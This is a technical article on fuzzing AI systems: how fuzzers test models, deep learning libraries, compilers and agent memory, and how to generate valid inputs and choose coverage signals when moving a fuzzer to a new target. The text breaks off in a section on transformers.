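# Scalability and generalisation limits of fuzzing across AI systems

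## How a fuzzer works and which parts of an AI system it can test

Fuzzing is a method of testing software on large numbers of inputs. A program called the fuzzer generates or alters the inputs, runs the system under test (the target) on them, and records the runs that fail. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), Miller and colleagues coined the word in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Adobe have since made fuzzing part of their software development, mostly to find security holes before attackers do.

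From about 2017 researchers also began to fuzz AI systems: trained models, the libraries and compilers that run them, and whole applications such as self-driving software. A fuzzer that works well on an image classifier may be useless on a compiler, and one that works on a small network may stall on a large one. To move a fuzzer to a new AI system, one needs to know which of its parts depend on the old system, and it helps to follow a fuzzer through a run.

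### The loop on a small example

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They then reduced every weight and intermediate value from 32 bits to 16. Engineers use this technique, called quantisation, to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and they want to know what errors it introduces. The two versions of the network gave the same answer on all 10,000 images in the test set.

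Their fuzzer, TensorFuzz, searched the neighbourhood of those images. One turn of its loop goes like this:

1. Pick a seed, meaning an existing input from which the fuzzer makes new ones. At the start the seeds are ordinary test images. Later the pool also holds altered images, and TensorFuzz favours recent arrivals: the chance of picking a seed falls off as e^(−age), where age is the time since it joined the pool.
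2. Mutate it. The fuzzer adds random noise to the pixels, but no pixel may end up more than 0.4 away from its value in the original image. A person would still read the same digit in nearly every case.
3. Run the target. Both versions of the network classify the altered image.
4. Read the feedback signal, which is whatever the fuzzer measures during a run to decide which inputs to keep. TensorFuzz reads the activations, the values that the units of the 32-bit network compute on the way to an answer, and looks up the most similar set of activations it has stored. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the input counts as new.
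5. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run was a failure. Here a run fails if the two versions name different digits.
6. Keep or discard. An image with new activations joins the pool of seeds. An image on which the versions disagree goes on the list of failures. The fuzzer throws the rest away.

The fuzzer found disagreements for 70% of the images that Odena and Goodfellow tried. A random search with the same number of mutations, but without step 4's guidance, found none. The experiment was small, with one simple network and a published graph of ten runs, but the comparison isolates the effect of feedback. With feedback, the next mutation can start from a kept image and go a little further.

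A campaign is one complete run of such a loop, with a fixed limit on time, tests or money. Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much they observe of the target while it runs. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic, which usually makes it much slower. A grey-box fuzzer, such as TensorFuzz, quickly collects partial information about the internals, which leaves time for more tests.

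TensorFuzz was one of a handful of early tools. A year before it, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error, so nobody had to label the test images by hand. It calculated which changes to an input would make the networks disagree while raising neuron coverage, rather than mutating inputs at random. Neuron coverage, which the paper introduced, is the share of a network's units whose activation has met a set condition during testing. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) then ran a full mutate-and-keep loop on seven networks, some of them built for the large ImageNet collection of photographs, with six interchangeable coverage measures as feedback.

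### Four execution layers

All three tools changed the input to a trained model. The model is only one level, or execution layer, of an AI system's software, and a fuzzer can attack something different at each layer.

The model consists of learned numbers and a recipe for combining them. A library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, supplies the operations in the recipe. These operations work on tensors, which are arrays of values with any number of dimensions. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) describe a tensor by four properties: the type of its values, the number of its dimensions, its shape and the values themselves. For example, a tensor of shape (3, 4, 5) holds 60 values. A programmer uses each operation through the library's API (application programming interface), a set of named functions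 with rules about what they accept. The function calls a kernel, low-level code that does the arithmetic. The library has separate kernels for the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, and the GPU, a chip that performs many calculations at once.

A deep learning compiler translates a whole model into faster code for a particular device. It works in a series of passes, each of which rearranges the computation and should not change the result. The compiler and the device code make up one layer. The last layer is the application, such as a driving system with its sensors and controls, or an agent, which is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks in several steps with tools and a memory.

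A fuzzer can expose a fault in a different layer from the one it exercises. In the digit example, the fuzzer altered the model's input images, but the failures came from the number format used to run the model.

### What each step takes for granted

Mutation relies on small changes that keep the input acceptable to the target and, if the target is a model, keep the correct answer the same. Adding noise to an image of a digit meets both conditions. Noise can't be added to text in the same way, so to test a small language model, Odena and Goodfellow wrote a second mutator that deletes, adds or replaces single characters. Xie and colleagues' fuzzer can change an image's brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, within limits on pixel changes, but it can apply only one shift, rotation, scaling or shear per image, because several in a row tend to produce a picture that means nothing to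 a person. Ordinary fuzzers flip bits and splice files together. Programs reject most of the resulting inputs in their early checks, and Xie and colleagues note that such fuzzers usually find only shallow bugs such as parsing errors.

Each run has to be repeatable and must not affect the next one. Neural networks don't fully meet the first condition, because some GPU calculations give slightly different results each time. TensorFuzz tolerates the occasional duplicate this can add to its pool. Agents fail the second condition when a test question writes something into their memory. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in fuzzing the long-term memory of language-model agents. Its tool, U-Fuzz, has to copy the stored memory before each run or, if the system doesn't allow copying, rebuild it by replaying the interactions that produced it.

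Feedback helps a fuzzer only if a change in the measurement indicates new behaviour. For ordinary software, the usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's branches or lines that the tests have executed. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network because, as Odena and Goodfellow explain, most branches in the underlying code depend on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers inside them. The network therefore runs the same lines for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of an 8. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage. Code coverage is more informative for the software library beneath the network, because a library fuzzer varies the shapes and types of tensors, and the library's code branches on those.

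Keeping an input helps only if the inputs mutated from it resemble it. In the encoding Qin and colleagues use for tensors, changing a single byte can turn a 3-by-4 tensor into a 3-by-4-by-2 one and alter how the fuzzer interprets everything after that byte.

The oracle can detect a failure only if it produces a visible sign, such as the crash that a broken kernel may cause. A classifier that mistakes a 3 for an 8 keeps running normally. TensorFuzz addressed this with a differential test, which runs the same input on two implementations and flags a disagreement, but that requires a second implementation worth comparing with. *ToFu* (2026) reports the same problem for the tools that language models call, where conventional signals such as crashes, memory-safety violations and failed assertions miss many of the vulnerabilities.

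The table compares four targets. Its compiler row describes Tzer, a 2022 fuzzer that works on the compiler's intermediate representation, the form a program takes between compiler passes.

| Target | Input | Feedback | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Xie and colleagues) | A photograph or digit after changes that preserve its meaning | Any of six measures of coverage over the network's units | The predicted label changes |
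| PyTorch operation (Qin and colleagues) | Bytes that a harness, a short piece of connecting code, turns into tensors and calls the operation on | Branches executed in the library's C++ code | A crash, or the CPU and GPU versions disagree |
| Compiler (Tzer) | An intermediate representation together with a sequence of passes | Coverage of the compiler's code | A crash, an unexpected exception, inconsistent results or a slowdown |
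| Language-model agent (Meng and colleagues) | A question together with the state of the agent's memory | Newly reached memory entries, new patterns of retrieval, shifts in ranking | The answer or the retrieved memory breaks the relation expected after the change, for example that a paraphrase should get the same answer |

No cell in the table could be reused unchanged in another row. Code coverage comes closest, since it appears for both the library and the compiler, but the fuzzer has to instrument a different program for each.

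### What "generalises" and "scales" can mean

The claim that a fuzzer generalises can mean that it also finds failures on a new target, that inputs that caused failures on the old target also cause them on the new one, or that the fuzzer still outperforms the rivals it beat on the old target. The first two are forms of transfer, which is success on a target other than the one the fuzzer or its tests were developed for. Evidence for one of these three claims is weak evidence for the others.

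Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 models trained on five datasets, from road images to malicious PDF files, and found errors in all of them. This is good evidence that the tool works on many kinds of model, but the failing inputs it finds may not carry over from one model to another. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which similar models disagree, so for each failure, at least one model of the same kind gave a different answer. Someone who wanted tests that would also break the next model would need another method, or would at least have to check separately whether the inputs transfer.

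Meng and colleagues found that U-Fuzz beat every rival on all four memory systems they tested, but which of its two partial versions did better depended on the system. With a budget of 8,000 runs on one benchmark, U-Fuzz found an average of 45, 73, 62 and 54 distinct failures on the four systems, while no outside method found more than 36. A version that alters only the question beat a version that alters only the memory on three of the systems, for example by 33 failures to 27 on Mem0. On the fourth, Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, the memory version won by 51 to 40, so a team that chose between the two versions by testing them on Mem0 would have chosen the weaker one for Graphiti. These are averages of three repeats, and the gap on Graphiti is several times the spread between repeats.

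"Scales" can mean two things, and each needs separate evidence. It can mean that a fuzzer copes with a larger target, such as a network with more units or an application with more components. Xie and colleagues make this kind of claim when they take DeepHunter from small digit classifiers to ImageNet networks. It can also mean that a fuzzer makes good use of a larger budget and keeps finding new failures after the easy ones have run out. Meng and colleagues found that the question-only version of their tool started fast but levelled off as it ran out of possible rewordings, so a short campaign would have overstated its performance. The memory-only version started slowly but went on to find failures that the question-only version could not reach.

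### What researchers have fuzzed so far

A survey from August 2026 collected 125 studies that fuzz AI systems and sorted them by layer. Of these, 59 targeted models, 38 libraries and frameworks, 14 compilers and their device code, and 13 whole systems. The field grew from four studies in 2018 to 29 in 2025. Only one study covered two layers, model and system, which suggests that researchers have barely tested whether a method that works on one layer also works on another.

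The survey also groups studies by the oracle they use. Forty-four check behaviour against rules or specifications, 35 compare implementations or models, 26 look for crashes and exceptions, and 25 look for unexplained inconsistencies in behaviour. A study can appear in more than one group. Wrong predictions are the most common kind of failure, appearing in 49 studies, while safety violations appear in six.

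The surveyors got these numbers by searching five scholarly databases for work from January 2015 to February 2026. They found 3,905 records, or 1,996 after removing duplicates. Keyword filters and a manual reading of titles and abstracts left 45 papers. The surveyors added 167 more by following those papers' references and the later papers that cite them. A quality check and a reading of the full texts left 125. Most of the candidates came from citation links to the 45 core papers, so the survey could be missing a line of work that neither cites those papers nor is cited by them. The surveyors also required a recognisable fuzzing loop, which excludes most research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker optimises to fool a model). With a looser definition, the model layer's lead would probably be even larger.

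Two language models drafted the labels, a person corrected them against the original paper, and a second person checked the result. The two people initially agreed on 144 of the 208 papers that reached this stage (69.2%) and settled the rest by rereading and discussion. The surveyors treat this figure as a sign of how hard the task was, not as a measure of reliability. It cannot serve as an error rate for the layer counts because it also covers decisions about whether a paper belonged in the survey, but some of the disagreements were about a paper's primary target. The gap between 59 and 38 is wide enough that some mislabelling would not change which is larger, but it could change the order of compilers and whole systems, at 14 and 13.

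### Two views on carrying a fuzzer over

The survey concludes that one strategy is unlikely to suffice for all targets, because image transformations, tensor shapes, compiler grammars and driving scenarios call for different inputs, mutations, feedback and validity checks. It favours reusable frameworks for the common stages of the loop that preserve the rules and meaning particular to each target.

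Other researchers propose keeping a general fuzzing engine and automating the parts specific to each target. Qin and colleagues used libFuzzer, an established fuzzer for ordinary software, to test PyTorch and TensorFlow, with a language model writing the harness for each operation. They argue that this lets testers draw on decades of research on such engines "instead of developing fuzzers from scratch". *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar way of splitting the work in Fuzz4All, where one language model writes a concise prompt about the target and another generates the inputs. The review reports that this design has worked across several programming languages.

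Both camps accept that every new target needs something of its own, but they disagree about whether a machine can supply it with little effort. In *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026), a coding agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and wrote a dedicated input generator for each. The generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of the seven. Adding coverage guidance to them typically gained less than 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the same guidance did help the human-written generators. This partly undercuts the idea of a general engine, because the procedure for writing generators carried over from library to library, while the classic feedback loop became nearly superfluous.

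This result seems to contradict the digit example, where the figure was 70% with feedback and zero without it. The difference in inputs may explain why. An input generator for a compiler can build in knowledge of types and inheritance that random search would take a very long time to find, whereas nobody knows in advance which noise pattern will make two copies of a network disagree. None of the seven Java libraries was an AI system, so the result is a reason to try the method on AI libraries and compilers, but a weaker reason to expect it to work on models.

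Automatic generators also do not supply an oracle for judging whether an output is correct. Vikram and Padhye's comparison measures branch coverage, which does not show whether an answer is right. Qin and colleagues could use one general rule, that an operation should give the same result on CPU and GPU, because the library supplies both versions of its operations. Meng and colleagues had no second agent to compare with, so they had to specify what a correct agent should do after each kind of change.

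## Producing valid inputs for a new library or interface

A fuzzer's inputs must pass a new library's checks before they can test anything deep in the library. PyTorch and TensorFlow check each call's arguments and raise an exception if they are invalid, usually before any kernel runs. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes existing methods as "highly targeted to specific libraries".

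### Why random inputs fail

Conv2D is a TensorFlow operation that slides a small array of weights, called the filter, across a batch of images. Qin and colleagues list its main constraints:

- The input tensor has exactly four dimensions.
- Its data type is one of six.
- The filter also has four dimensions.
- The third dimension of the filter has the same length as the last dimension of the input, because both count the image's channels (red, green and blue, for instance).
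- The strides, which set how far the filter moves at each step, are a list of exactly four numbers.
- The first and last of those numbers are 1.

Suppose a generator randomly picks each tensor's number of dimensions from 0 to 4, the data type from 20 options, and every length and stride from 16 values. Both tensors have the required four dimensions once in 25 tries. Only 6 of the 20 data types are allowed, the channel counts agree once in 16 tries, and both outer strides are 1 once in 256. About one input in 340,000 is therefore valid, even if the list of strides always has the right length.

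PyTorch's convolution has different rules from TensorFlow's. Kim, Kim and colleagues give a simplified version of its checks in *Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries*. The channel count is the second dimension of the input, not the last, and it must equal the second dimension of the weights multiplied by the number of groups, which is a further argument. The image must also be large enough for the filter, so its height plus twice the padding must be at least dilation × (filter height − 1) + 1, where dilation is the spacing between the filter's weights. A generator written for TensorFlow's convolution would therefore produce mostly invalid inputs for PyTorch's.

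*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the validity ratio, the share of generated inputs that the target does not reject as malformed. The ratio averaged 13.9% for random inputs. PyTorch accepted 66% of random inputs to ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, while TensorFlow accepted none of those to its matrix inversion operation.

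Qin and colleagues found a bug in PyTorch's torch.combinations that only valid inputs can reach. The function lists the ways to choose a given number of elements from a tensor. They asked for every choice of 10 elements out of 11, with repeats allowed. The result has 184,756 entries, but the library first builds all 11^10 ordered sequences, about 26 billion, and then filters them. The documentation allows this call, but it used up the memory and hung.

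### Turning bytes into a tensor

FlashFuzz, the tool that Qin and colleagues built around libFuzzer in September 2025, has a harness for torch.fmod, which computes the remainder of a division for each element of a tensor. libFuzzer supplies an array of bytes, which the harness decodes like this:

1. Read the data type. The first byte is 0x13, which is 19 in decimal. FlashFuzz supports 12 PyTorch types, so the harness divides by 12 and takes the remainder, 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
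2. Read the number of dimensions. The next byte is 0x0A, or 10. Its remainder after division by 4 is 2, so the tensor has two dimensions.
3. Read the shape. Each dimension takes four bytes, and the harness keeps the remainder after division by 16. Here this gives 3 and 4.
4. Read the values. A 3-by-4 tensor has 12 elements of four bytes each, so the harness takes the next 48 bytes.
5. Call fmod with the tensor and a divisor, and watch for exceptions.

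Because the harness uses remainders, every possible byte gives a legal type and a legal number of dimensions, so no mutation can make the tensor itself malformed. The drawback is the sensitivity to single bytes mentioned earlier. For example, changing the first byte from 0x13 to 0x14 makes the type an 8-bit integer, so the harness reads 12 bytes of values instead of 48, and all the numbers in the tensor change.

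The array also has a fixed length of 128 bytes, and the harness fills any missing values with 1. In the largest two-dimensional tensor it can build, 15 by 15, at most 29 of the 225 floating-point values come from the fuzzer and the rest are ones. This padding hardly matters for bugs that depend on shape, but it could hide bugs that depend on particular values deep inside a large tensor. The fmod harness did find a bug that depends on a value, a crash caused by a certain large negative divisor, which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

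Taking remainders is not enough to produce valid inputs for Conv2D, because its arguments depend on one another. Its harness also fixes both tensors at four dimensions, sets the first and last strides to 1, and copies the input's channel count into the filter's shape so that the two always match. Nearly every byte array then produces a valid call, but the fuzzer can no longer test what happens when those values are wrong.

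### Where the constraints can come from

Someone must find the rules for valid inputs before a harness can enforce them. Researchers have tried at least six sources for these rules, and each source leaves different work to do for the next library.

*Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents FreeFuzz, which runs working open-source programs on an instrumented copy of the library, records the types, shapes and values of the arguments, and mutates them at random. Nothing in this procedure preserves the relations between arguments, so a mutation can easily break them. Another library needs its own instrumentation and a supply of working programs, which a young or private library may lack. *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022) presents DeepREL, which pairs functions that look alike in their documentation and tries up to 100 recorded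 valid calls of one on the other. This extends the recordings to more functions of the same library, but a new library still needs its own initial recordings.

DocTer extracts input constraints from a library's documentation. According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023), it derives extraction rules from sentence patterns in a hand-annotated sample of function descriptions, then applies them to the rest of the documentation. Naziri and colleagues show that this approach can miss how inputs must relate to each other. Their example is torch.add, which adds two tensors. The tensors' shapes need not match exactly, because the library can stretch a dimension of length 1 to fit (a convention called broadcasting). Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are compatible, for example, while (3, 4) and (2, 4) are not. The page for torch.add mentions broadcasting, but the rule is on another page.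 DocTer extracted five constraints for the function, none of which relates one tensor to the other.

A new library needs new annotations and correct documentation. In one comparison, DocTer obtained constraints for 608 of 610 TensorFlow operations and 205 of 485 PyTorch operations, because the others had no usable documentation. Accuracy also varies. *Automatic Unit Test Generation for Deep Learning Frameworks based on API Knowledge* (2023) reports that 92.75% of the data-type constraints mined for PyTorch were correct, compared with 76.20% for TensorFlow.

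That comparison comes from *ACETest* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023), which extracts constraints from the library's source code instead. The tool relies on these libraries' conventions of checking an operation's input before branching into device-specific code and calling a shared error function when a check fails. ACETest traces backwards from those error calls to find the checking code, then translates the conditions for passing the checks into formulas. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy the formulas, and these become the test inputs.

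To support another library, a developer has to write code that lists its operations, specify for ACETest how functions such as "get the number of dimensions" behave, and write the final calls. For TensorFlow and PyTorch, these steps took about 300 lines of Python, 1,000 lines of C++ and 100 lines of Python, respectively. Shi and colleagues consider this work minimal, but Kim and colleagues found that ACETest's hand-written rules could not handle some of PyTorch's type checks and that adding rules would take significant effort. ACETest's own evaluation supports this finding. On 25 operations from each library, the tool recovered 87% of the checks along a typical path in TensorFlow but only 68% in PyTorch.

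Kim and colleagues' tool, Pathfinder, infers a library's input rules from its behaviour. It runs inputs, records which branches the program takes, and looks for a simple condition that separates the inputs that took one branch from those that took another. If a four-dimensional tensor passes a check and a three-dimensional one fails, the first guess might be "more than three dimensions". A solver creates an input that fits the guess, and Pathfinder corrects the guess if the input takes the wrong branch. For PyTorch's convolution, it inferred that both tensors need four dimensions, but not the multiplication that links their channels. Pathfinder needs no hand-written rules for a new library, but it does need a build that records branches and a generator that writes the calling code from the parameter types.

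TitanFuzz uses a language model to generate whole programs that call the target function, then mutates them with a second model. Adapting it to another library requires changing little beyond the prompts and the list of functions. The method depends on what the model learned in training, so it would presumably do worse on a library with little public code. Training can also give the model knowledge of input rules that other tools miss. Naziri and colleagues attribute TitanFuzz's higher coverage on TensorFlow in ten-minute runs to its implicit knowledge of how certain hardware-optimised kernels lay out memory.

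FlashFuzz uses a language model only to write the harnesses. The prompt contains the function's documentation, a C++ template and helper functions that turn bytes into types, shapes and tensors. FlashFuzz compiles the result, checks that it calls the right function, and returns any error to the model for another attempt. For a new library, a tester has to supply an instrumented build, a template with the library's setup code, and new helper functions. Tools outside deep learning work similarly. According to *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), PromptFuzz works from function signatures and documentation, and CKGFuzzer adds a map of the calls between functions, but both are largely limited to the public functions of libraries. OSS-Fuzz-Gen can target arbitrary functions, so it is a closer precedent for fuzzing an application without a documented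 interface.

Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, combines these sources. A language model proposes rules in a formal grammar, and Centaur keeps those that hold for every known valid input and passes them to a solver. Both libraries accept more than 97% of the inputs it generates. However, its results depend on the choice of model. On a sample of 100 TensorFlow functions, Centaur worked for 93 with its default, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but for only 54 with GPT-5 and 43 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model does not guarantee a better port, so a team that changes the model should check again how many functions work.

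*Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) treats extracting constraints as work done once per library, which is optimistic because libraries change. Naziri and colleagues ran their coverage comparisons on older releases of PyTorch and TensorFlow because moving Pathfinder to the current ones was "non-trivial".

### The same tools on PyTorch and TensorFlow

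Two studies ran several of these tools on both libraries. The table gives validity ratios in percent. Each comparison used only the functions that both tools support, so a tool in several comparisons has a range of ratios.

| Tool | Kim and colleagues: PyTorch | Kim and colleagues: TensorFlow | Qin and colleagues: PyTorch | Qin and colleagues: TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 15.24 | 85.19 | – | – |
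| ACETest | 59.93 | 35.21 | 53.07 | 38.60 |
| TitanFuzz | 69.68 | 62.46 | 61.22 | 54.23 |
| Pathfinder | 49.40–63.14 | 18.36–38.22 | 61.93 | 17.68 |
| FlashFuzz | – | – | 62.99–66.43 | 92.06–95.23 |

Neither library is harder for every fuzzer. Validity is much lower on TensorFlow for Pathfinder and ACETest, slightly lower for TitanFuzz, and higher for FreeFuzz and FlashFuzz. A fuzzer's result on one library therefore does not predict whether its validity will be higher or lower on the other.

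Part of Pathfinder's trouble may come from branches that the program takes differently when it runs the same input twice. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 103 such branches per function in PyTorch and 2,571 in TensorFlow. Pathfinder learns from branches, so it has to detect and discard the unreliable ones. It started slowly on TensorFlow.

ACETest's results are more puzzling, because it recovers TensorFlow's checks more completely than PyTorch's but produces a smaller share of valid inputs for TensorFlow. When Shi and colleagues ran the tool without the extracted constraints, its inputs passed TensorFlow's checks 24.17% of the time and PyTorch's 31.95%. Adding the constraints raised these rates to 32.51% and 43.66%, so most of the gap between the libraries existed without them. Anyone porting a generator can easily repeat this test to separate the quality of the constraints from the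 strictness of the library.

Validity ratios from different papers are hard to compare. Naziri and colleagues report a ratio of 43.21% for TitanFuzz on PyTorch, Qin and colleagues 61.22%, and Kim and colleagues 69.68%. The studies used different sets of functions, and Qin and colleagues replaced TitanFuzz's language model with a newer one. The choice of functions alone can double the ratio. Pathfinder, for example, reached 38.22% on the TensorFlow functions it shares with FreeFuzz and 18.36% on those it shares with ACETest.

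The number of functions a tool can test also matters. Qin and colleagues listed 1,576 candidate functions in PyTorch and 1,452 in TensorFlow. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 (73%) and 662 (46%) of them. On TensorFlow, 741 harnesses failed to compile or link, compared with 340 on PyTorch. FlashFuzz's TensorFlow ratios of over 90% therefore apply only to the roughly half of the library for which the language model wrote a working harness, and the rest may well be harder to test.

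A poor result for an established fuzzer on a new library may reflect the harness more than the engine. Kim and colleagues found that Pathfinder covered substantially more PyTorch code than libFuzzer, but Qin and colleagues found that FlashFuzz, which runs on libFuzzer, covered more than Pathfinder. The two studies used different budgets and functions but the same libFuzzer engine, so the harness is the most likely explanation for the difference. Kim and colleagues also note that randomly mutated inputs tend to fail input checks and then bring no new coverage to guide the engine.

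### How a high validity ratio can mislead

A harness that always passes the same 2-by-2 tensor could have a validity ratio of 100% but would test almost nothing. Qin and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, suggests that the problem is milder in practice. They regenerated the harnesses for 100 functions from each library, including those on which FlashFuzz had found crashes, with parts of the prompt missing. Coverage is the number of kernel branches reached.

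| Prompt | PyTorch validity | PyTorch coverage | TensorFlow validity | TensorFlow coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.75% | 2,501 | 92.89% | 1,336 |
| No documentation | 34.44% | 1,985 | 61.45% | 593 |
| No helper functions | 77.04% | 1,140 | 76.00% | 581 |
| Neither | 23.70% | 420 | 53.55% | 356 |

Removing the helper functions raised validity on PyTorch by 12 percentage points but cut coverage by more than half, probably because the language model wrote simpler harnesses that tried fewer types and shapes. Without the helper functions, the fuzzer also found no crashes on either library, while the complete version found two on PyTorch and nine on TensorFlow. A team that tuned its prompt for validity on PyTorch would have removed the helper functions and made the fuzzer worse. On TensorFlow, removing them lowered both validity and coverage, so the team would have noticed the mistake.

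FlashFuzz's ratio of valid inputs on TensorFlow may also be inflated, because TensorFlow performs some of its checks only in Python, the language most people use to call it, whereas FlashFuzz calls the C++ code underneath. An input that Python would have rejected can therefore count as valid. These missing checks may explain some of the difference between the ratios of 95% on TensorFlow and 66% on PyTorch. FlashFuzz's ratio on TensorFlow was two and a half times ACETest's, yet after the first three minutes the two tools had covered almost the same amount of code.

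Once a library accepts a reasonable share of a fuzzer's inputs, the variety of those inputs seems to matter more than a further rise in the acceptance rate. PyTorch accepted 97.03% of the inputs from IvySyn, a tool that mutates arguments according to their types, and IvySyn reached 24,322 branches. On the same functions, PyTorch accepted 49.40% of Pathfinder's inputs, but Pathfinder reached 47,114 branches. Centaur's inputs were nearly all valid, yet it had no statistically significant advantage in coverage over ACETest or TitanFuzz.

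Filters that raise validity can also discard useful inputs. In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from tensor shapes whether a call would succeed. Using these classifiers to filter ACETest's inputs raised the average share that were valid from 29.1% to 60.7%. For one TensorFlow function, the unfiltered tool produced 235 valid inputs out of 5,000. The filter let 332 through, of which 143 were valid. Filtering doubled the rate at which the tool produced valid inputs but lost about two in five of them. Molina and colleagues report that ACETest still found more than 90% of its bugs, provided at least 10% of the training examples were valid, so the filter is usually worth using. However, valid examples are hardest to collect for functions that reject nearly all inputs, which are the functions that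 most need a filter.

### Signs of a bad port

Mass rejection is the easiest sign to notice, but only if the tester checks each function separately, because an average acceptance rate of 60% can hide functions with rates near zero. The exception messages often name the missing rule. For example, PyTorch's message "batch2 must be a 3D tensor" shows the tester exactly what to fix. Language models can use this information too. When Naziri and colleagues withheld documentation and error messages from Centaur's model, the number of TensorFlow functions it could handle fell from 93 to 43 out of 100, and the number for PyTorch fell from 88 to 74.

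Flat coverage with high validity suggests that the harness is too narrow or tests the wrong thing. FlashFuzz discarded 72 PyTorch and 43 TensorFlow harnesses because they never called their target. In all ten that Qin and colleagues examined, the language model had written a call to a similar function instead. Such a harness compiles, runs and accepts inputs, so it appears to work unless there is an explicit check that it calls the target. Counting the distinct types, numbers of dimensions and shapes that reach the function will usually show whether the harness is too narrow.

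If a crash disappears when the tester repeats the call through the public interface, the harness has often bypassed a check. FlashFuzz reports a bug only if it also occurs through Python. Confirming a bug this way took 10 to 30 minutes, partly because someone had to translate the byte array into a Python call. In return, developers confirmed 41 of the 47 bugs that Qin and colleagues reported; they rejected four, one was a duplicate and one was still pending. The rule can also discard real bugs. Kim and colleagues found crashes that occurred only through C++ and others that occurred only through Python, even though the two interfaces are supposed to behave identically. If most crashes disappear in Python, the tester should copy Python's checks into the harness before running it again. If only a few do, the tester should examine them separately, because they can affect programs that call the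 C++ interface directly.

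## Choosing a feedback signal for a new model

Code coverage is nearly useless for a trained model, so its fuzzer has to measure the numbers inside the network instead. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen such measurements, called coverage criteria, nearly all developed on image classifiers. Before using a criterion on a new model, a tester needs to know whether the criterion still responds to new behaviour there and whether new behaviour is related to errors.

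### Neuron coverage on a four-unit network

Neuron coverage gives each unit a score of 0 or 1 and takes the average:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Here n is the number of units. The score cᵢ is 1 if at least one test input has raised unit i's activation to a chosen threshold t, and 0 if none has. Suppose a network has four units and a fuzzer runs inputs A, B and C, in that order.

| Unit | Input A | Input B | Input C |
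|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

After inputs A and B, the four units' highest activations are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. At t = 0.25, three of the four units count, so coverage is 0.75. At t = 0.75, only units 1 and 4 count, so coverage is 0.50. Input C raises coverage to 1.00 at the lower threshold but leaves it at 0.50 at the higher one.

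A fuzzer with the lower threshold keeps C, but the measure is then at its maximum and no later input can raise it. Testers call this saturation, and *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) identifies it as the weakness of neuron coverage because a few inputs can cause it. With the higher threshold, the fuzzer discards C even though C raised unit 2 from 0.4 to 0.7.

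### What the other criteria assume

Neuron coverage treats a unit like a line of code, which a test either executes or skips. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object that a unit below the activation threshold still influences the network's output, unlike a skipped line. They also argue that a layer's units work together, so scoring them individually misses most of what the layer does.

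K-multisection coverage still treats each unit separately, but it replaces the single threshold with k equal sections between the unit's lowest and highest activation on the training data. Coverage is the share of all sections that the tests have reached. If all four units in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, inputs A and B reach six of the 16 sections and C reaches three more. The criterion assumes that the range seen in training is the normal range and that every part of it is worth testing.

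Boundary coverage counts only activations above or below that range, and a variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. A, B and C would score zero on both. The assumption is that unusual activations accompany unusual behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, NLC (short for Neural Coverage), has no thresholds. For every pair of units in a layer, it computes the covariance, a measure of how much the two activations vary together across the tests. For a unit paired with itself, this is the variance. NLC averages the absolute values within each layer, then sums the averages over all layers. The assumption is that the more widely a layer's outputs spread, the more thoroughly the tests have explored it.

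Causality-aware coverage treats the network as a causal diagram, with an arrow for each connection between neighbouring layers. It measures the share of arrows for which a statistical test on the activations confirms that the first unit affects the second. A test set scores higher when the activations it produces reveal more of these connections.

These assumptions all concern how a network computes rather than whether its answer is right. A classifier can misclassify a digit even when every unit is well within its usual range.

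### Fitting the criteria to a transformer

Language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module lets the tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. A criterion written for image networks does not specify which of the many numbers in a block to count as units.

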